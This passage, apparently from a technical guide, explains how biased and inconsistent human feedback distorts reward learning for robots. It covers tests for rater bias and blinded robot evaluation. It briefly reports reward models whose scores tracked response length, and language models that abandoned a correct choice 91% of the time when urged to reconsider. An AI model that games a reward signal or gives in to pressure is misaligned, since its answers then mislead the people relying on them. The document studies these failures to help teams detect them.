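The first four methods use a neural network that only approximates how a person plans. Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. That is true for people who make no random errors, for whom exact planning does best. But for people who do make them, learning the biases did far better than exact planning that assumed perfect choices. Since real people make random errors, the results favor learning the biases more than the paper's conclusion suggests. An exact planner that also allowed for random errors might do best, but the paper doesn't report one.

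Without the assumption of competence or any tasks with known rewards, the same network earned only about 3% of the possible reward. It still predicted what people would do at least as well as the other methods did, and this combination is the failure that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Reddy and colleagues estimated people's false beliefs from tasks with known rewards, but such estimates may not carry over to new tasks. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone who is overconfident when parking may be cautious when handling glasses, so the known tasks should resemble the new ones as closely as possible.

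Combining several kinds of feedback can help if each has different errors. If the householder always steers the robot round the tiles but says she has no preference between the routes, fear of slipping becomes a better explanation than a preference for carpet. Jeon and colleagues' choice model can combine different kinds of feedback, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six. But what she says is also behaviour, so the learner has to assume that she answers honestly and knows her own preferences. And some errors affect every kind of feedback, as false beliefs did in the experiment with the cartoon elf.

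### Choosing a repair

All these repairs need some evidence from outside the biased data. A team should therefore start by getting trusted answers for a small random sample, from an expert, a sensor or the robot's owner. It can then choose according to what the sample reveals:

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Errors go both ways, and some people or kinds of input are less accurate | Reweight, with a separate β for each |
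| Errors go one way, and something in the record shows which choices they affect | Reweight each choice |
| Errors go one way, and the team can measure their cause and size | Model the bias |
| One source is badly biased, and enough good data remain without it | Discard that source |
| Nearly everyone shares the error, and the team can't measure its size | Collect again |

Reweighting is the easiest fix, and it does little harm if the weights are only roughly right. A model of the bias can extract more information from the same data, but it can reverse the ranking if it is wrong. Before relying on such a model, the team should vary its parameters within their margin of error and check whether the robot's behaviour changes. If f could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, the team can't tell from the votes which of the two shirts is better.

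Discarding labels can make an estimate more accurate when they share a large error. Suppose 100 annotators judge the distance to a pedestrian with a random error of 0.5 m each, and 80 of them used a screen that makes everything look 0.3 m farther away. The average of all 100 will typically be off by about 0.25 m, while the average of the other 20 will be off by about 0.11 m. The team should first check what else would be lost. If those 80 people labelled all the night scenes, the car would have no labelled night scenes to learn from.

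A team that collects labels again should change the question as well as the raters. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two attempts on each quality separately. On four real and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that learned from success labels or from a single overall choice. In the shirt example, raters could say that B was faster and A was neater, and the owner could then give speed no weight. Separate questions won't help if raters misjudge the quality itself, such as the risk of a manoeuvre. The team would then need to give raters better information or measure the quality instead.

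The team also has to decide when the robot should stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues' robot stops when it calculates that the next answer is worth less than the effort of asking. It calculates that value with its own model of the person, so if three quarters of people favour the quick fold and the model leaves out their bias, the robot will soon be confident that B is better and stop asking.

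## Testing whether the data and the robot are still biased

Because a learner can be confident and wrong, the team needs tests that don't rely on the learner's own estimates. The easiest tests to run reuse clips that people are already rating, while the hardest requires special software and involves deceiving the raters.

### Repeats and reversals

The simplest test is to show a rater the same clip again a few days later. This measures how inconsistently one person labels, which kappa between two people can't distinguish from a difference of opinion. A few changed answers are normal. A rater who labels folds "good" or "bad" and has a 5% chance of a slip each time will change about 10% of her answers. If she changes 20%, each answer has about an 11% chance of being a slip, and the team should find out which clips or rules are causing the slips.

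The direction of the changes can also show whether raters' standards have shifted. Suppose raters change 30 answers out of 200, and 24 of the changes are from "good" to "bad". Random slips would produce a split this uneven only about once in 700 tests, so the raters have probably become stricter. Repeating the ratings can't detect an error that a person makes every time, such as always preferring quick folds. It also makes people look more consistent than they are if they remember their first answers.

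Similar tests have found a lot of inconsistency in ratings of language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One person gave the same "Hello" and its routine reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

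Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion to report. They classified 25 of 44 exact repeats with conflicting scores as non-attitudes. That share doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are, because they selected the 44 for their conflicting scores and classified them partly by how bland the content was. But the greeting example is still relevant to robot projects. If people have no view on how an arm should cross an empty table, the form should let them say so.

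For comparisons, the team can show the same pair again with the left and right clips swapped. A rater who judges by quality will choose the same clip both times. Careless raters will choose the left side both times about as often as the right, so if people choose left both times in 24 pairs and right both times in only six, the team should suspect a bias toward the left. When raters score clips one at a time, the team can reverse the sequence so that most clips follow a different one, which can expose a contrast effect. Neither test detects a bias toward something in the clips themselves, such as a preference for quick folding, because the clips show the same thing in any position.

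### Known answers and split panels

Items with known answers can reveal errors that all the raters make. The team mixes in clips for which a sensor has measured the distance, or pairs of shirts that the owner has already judged. A rater who is normally right 90% of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 right only about 1% of the time, so the team should talk to her if she scores that low. If most of the panel misses the same item, either the raters share a misunderstanding or the answer key is wrong.

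This test covers only the kinds of error the team thought to include, and teams tend to choose clear-cut items. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and did well on unambiguous items. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how someone rates the hard cases.

To test for hindsight and outcome bias, the team can split the panel at random. Half of the raters see the whole clip and the others see it stop at the decision, as in an outcome-blind review. The team should analyse crashes and safe endings separately because their effects can cancel out. If a safe ending raises the share of "good" ratings from 50% to 60% and a crash lowers it from 50% to 40%, the average across an even mix of the two stays at 50% and the bias is invisible. A split panel can't detect an error that both halves make, such as a false belief that the kitchen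 tiles are slippery.

### How many ratings a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real bias. The number of ratings needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the average of the two groups' shares of "good" ratings, and d is the difference between them. The 15.7 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If seeing the ending shifts "good" ratings from 50% to 55%, detecting the shift takes about 1,570 ratings per group. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 390. With only 100 ratings per group, the team can reliably detect a shift of about 20 points, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that seeing the ending has no effect.

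The formula is valid only for independent ratings, and 50 ratings from one strict person are not independent. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, 1,570 ratings, 50 from each person, are about as informative as 455 independent ones. A good solution is to show each rater the ending of some clips but not others, so that the rater's strictness affects both groups equally.

### Handing a choice back altered

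In the most elaborate test, a rater picks one of two clips, and the form then presents the other clip as her choice and asks why she preferred it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran this test on the kind of data used to train chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of each worker's pairs, the next page showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as the one selected. The workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

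The explanations people wrote are more informative than the headline figure:

| What the written reason matched | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The person noticed the swap | 9.0% |
| The response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Neither, only vague praise | 35.5% |

About a third of the time, people were still describing their real choice, and may not have reread the page. Only a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the response they hadn't chosen. Participants also agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, so the responses in many pairs were probably close in quality. Wu had also recorded the original choices before swapping them. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels, but it is good evidence that a fluent written reason doesn't prove that someone considered the choice carefully.

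The participants in this experiment didn't judge robots. A robotics team that tries it should expect most swaps to pass unnoticed, since people missed 87% of them in the original experiments with photographs of faces. The team should be alarmed if raters accept a swap between clips that plainly differ, such as one that ends with a folded shirt and one that ends with the shirt on the floor, and then praise the failure. The test doesn't show which way the original choices were biased. The team must also tell raters about the deception afterwards and keep the altered answers out of the training data.

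### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons of chatbot responses after reversing some of the labels at random. The smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. But the average gap between its rewards for preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were reversed. In a larger model, the gap halved at 33%.

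Random reversals should have this effect. If shirt A leads by one unit of reward, reversing a fifth of the labels cuts its share of the votes from 73% to 64%, so the learner infers a lead of 0.57 units but still ranks A first. Wu's result is therefore partly reassuring about random error. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more harm, flipping 40% of the model's preferences. That is a harsh test, though, because undecided raters would get only about half of the close pairs wrong.

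When Wu reversed half the labels, they no longer contained any information. Picking the response with the highest reward then worked no better than picking one at random, yet the reward of the chosen response kept rising with more candidates to choose from. Likewise, a robot's rising reward during training isn't evidence that it is folding better. The scores from the reward model trained on the half-reversed labels also tended to follow response length. A robotics team can similarly check whether its reward model's scores track something irrelevant, such as clip length.

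These tests are still needed when language models replace people. Wu falsely told 15 models, most of them now at least a year old, that they had chosen the opposite response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### Removing inconsistent people

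Deleting inconsistent raters' answers can change the majority verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent people flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

The result shows that filtering matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent even if she pays little attention, so the filter may automatically favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering improves the reward model. A team that repeats the analysis should also run it with the same number of people removed at random, because some close verdicts will flip whenever the panel shrinks.

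Filtering may also remove legitimate minority views, and how likely this is depends on what the filter measures. A filter that removes people who disagree with the majority will remove the one rater who likes soft folds. She will pass a filter that checks whether people contradict themselves on repeated questions, as long as she likes soft folds every time. But that filter could still remove someone who values both neatness and speed and whose answer depends on which she thinks of first, even though her changing answers accurately reflect her divided opinion.

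Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little to explain which raters were inconsistent, so the filter doesn't obviously target a particular group. But it does remove more permissive raters, and permissiveness can be a considered view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that kept each annotator's perspective beat majority vote on subjective tasks. For the laundry robot, it would be safer to give inconsistent answers less weight than to remove the raters who gave them, and to check whose preferences the robot serves less well as a result.

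### Auditing the raters' condition

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. A filter would miss this if it affected most of the panel. If 30% of the labels come from strained raters, who choose the cautious manoeuvre 20 percentage points more often than they otherwise would, its overall share rises by 6 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce that shift.

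This is still a hypothesis, and the paper proposes a plan for testing it. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses. One of the paper's five predictions is that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer emotionally validating responses. Testing that prediction requires companies' internal records. The proposed public audit would instead compare how chatbots respond to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. A difference between chatbots could have many causes, so it wouldn't show that raters' stress was responsible.

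A robotics team could test the idea more directly because it controls the queue. It could randomly assign raters to watch an hour of either crashes or uneventful drives, then have everyone rate the same ordinary clips. A difference between the two groups' ratings would show a short-term effect of the crash footage, although the cause could be a contrast effect rather than stress.

### Keeping the tester from knowing which robot is running

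Good test results on the data don't guarantee a good robot, so the team also has to test the robot. Testers can bias the results before scoring begins. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had three kinds of tester run the same models on two tasks. The models' developers got better results than the other testers because they watched earlier runs and placed the objects where the robot was more likely to succeed. Testers who were new to the task got unstable results. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing which model was running, since the developers also had more expertise and more reason to want a good score.

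Yakefu and colleagues propose a simple way to protect comparisons between models from the tester's bias. The tester sets up the scene, software then picks a model at random, and the tester supervises the run without knowing which model it is. A favourable placement is then equally likely to help any of the models.

Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, used a fuller version for 1,800 real-world trials:

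1. The tester arranges the objects to match a reference picture overlaid on the camera view.
2. Every robot program under comparison runs once from that arrangement, in random order, and the tester resets the scene after each run.
3. The tester, who doesn't know which program is running, answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
4. The tester moves on to the next arrangement.

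Different people later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. Their answers differed from the originals by 2.3% on success and 6.3% on the detailed questions. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same kind of random order and gives a second reason for it: changes in lighting, wear and the tester's attention then affect all versions about equally.

Other recent evaluations use different methods to hide which program controls the robot. Atreya and colleagues explain that evaluators in RoboArena see only the network addresses of the two programs. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), the operator saw an anonymous label, and the order of the programs rotated over 28 matched arrangements and 420 trials. However, two of the five programs mostly ran in later sessions on saved arrangements, so changes in the laboratory could have affected them differently.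 *SiMDex* (2026) had operators from outside the research team run the whole evaluation. This was sensible because the operators also decided when to switch the robot to its next instruction, and someone who hoped for a particular result could have timed the switch to favor it.

Blinding can fail if the operator can recognise a model by how it moves. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) shuffled anonymous models in a queue, with breaks between groups to limit fatigue. But some of the models only jittered in place, and an operator would soon have learned to spot those. They say their method separates running a trial from judging it, but the operator also recorded whether each run succeeded. They assert that blinding reduced bias but don't compare blind trials with open ones.

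A team can check its blinding by asking testers to guess which version is running. With two versions, 65 correct guesses out of 100 would be unlikely to happen by chance. The testers should guess early in the run, because later they may assume that the better performance came from the new version.

### How many trials, and how far evaluators agree

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, notes that real-robot evaluations typically run each version fewer than 25 times per condition. By the formula above, 25 runs of each version can reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more in success rate, and 50 runs a difference of about 28 or more. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that scoring partial progress distinguished between robot programs sooner than recording only success or failure. Its method checks the evidence after each trial and stops once the answer is clear enough,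 which reduced the number of trials by up to 70%. An ordinary significance test can't be used this way, because repeating it and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm.

Someone still has to judge the robot's runs. Four papers from autumn 2026 report how much such judges agree: *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), *R2S-Eval* (2026), *BOT-Scale* (2026) and *RIFT* (2026).

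| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Navasardyan and colleagues | The better of two robot runs (200 pairs, two people) | 88% |
| *R2S-Eval* | The better of two simulated runs, with identities hidden and order random (two sets of 200 pairs, three people) | All three agreed on 78.5% and 80.0% |
| *BOT-Scale* | Quality of 800 simulated runs, from 1 to 5 (eight people) | Single-rater correlation of 0.82 |
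| *RIFT* | The better of two simulated copies of a photographed scene, with identities hidden | 69.3% |
| *RIFT* | Which copy was readier for a robot to work in | 48.0% |

The first two rows are closer than they look. When three people choose between two options, at least two always agree, so the figures for *R2S-Eval* correspond to about 86% agreement between any two people. Agreement is much lower in the last row, where raters could also call a tie, so random answers would match about a third of the time. *RIFT* explains that people can't judge by eye whether a grip will hold or how wide a gap is when it's under a centimetre. Blinding prevents favouritism but doesn't make these details visible in the pictures.

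Raters who agree closely can still make the same mistakes, even in *BOT-Scale*, where a ninth rater would have raised the reliability of the average score by only 0.003. Navasardyan and colleagues found that their two annotators sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events when they compared whole videos. Asking annotators separately whether the robot dropped anything or had to try again would catch some of these oversights.

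*RobotArena ∞* (2025) collected 8,749 blind comparisons of simulated runs and reported that people judged more accurately when they had to explain their choices in writing. This is compatible with Wu's result, because having to write may make people watch more closely even if their stated reasons aren't what decided their choice.

### Looking for the bias itself

A blind trial can rank two versions of a robot fairly and still not reveal a bias that both learned from their raters. If the evaluators also like quick folding, they will prefer the robot that folds shirts quickly but crumples them. The final test therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the evaluators, such as the owner's judgment or a measurement of the creases.

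The team can also build scenes that differ only in the suspected cause of the bias. To test whether the household robot has learned to avoid tiles from a teacher who fears slipping on them, the team can let it choose between two routes of equal length and grip, one tiled and one carpeted, and swap their positions between runs. If the robot takes the carpet in 45 of 50 runs, it has learned to avoid tiles, and the team must then ask the householder whether she wants it to.
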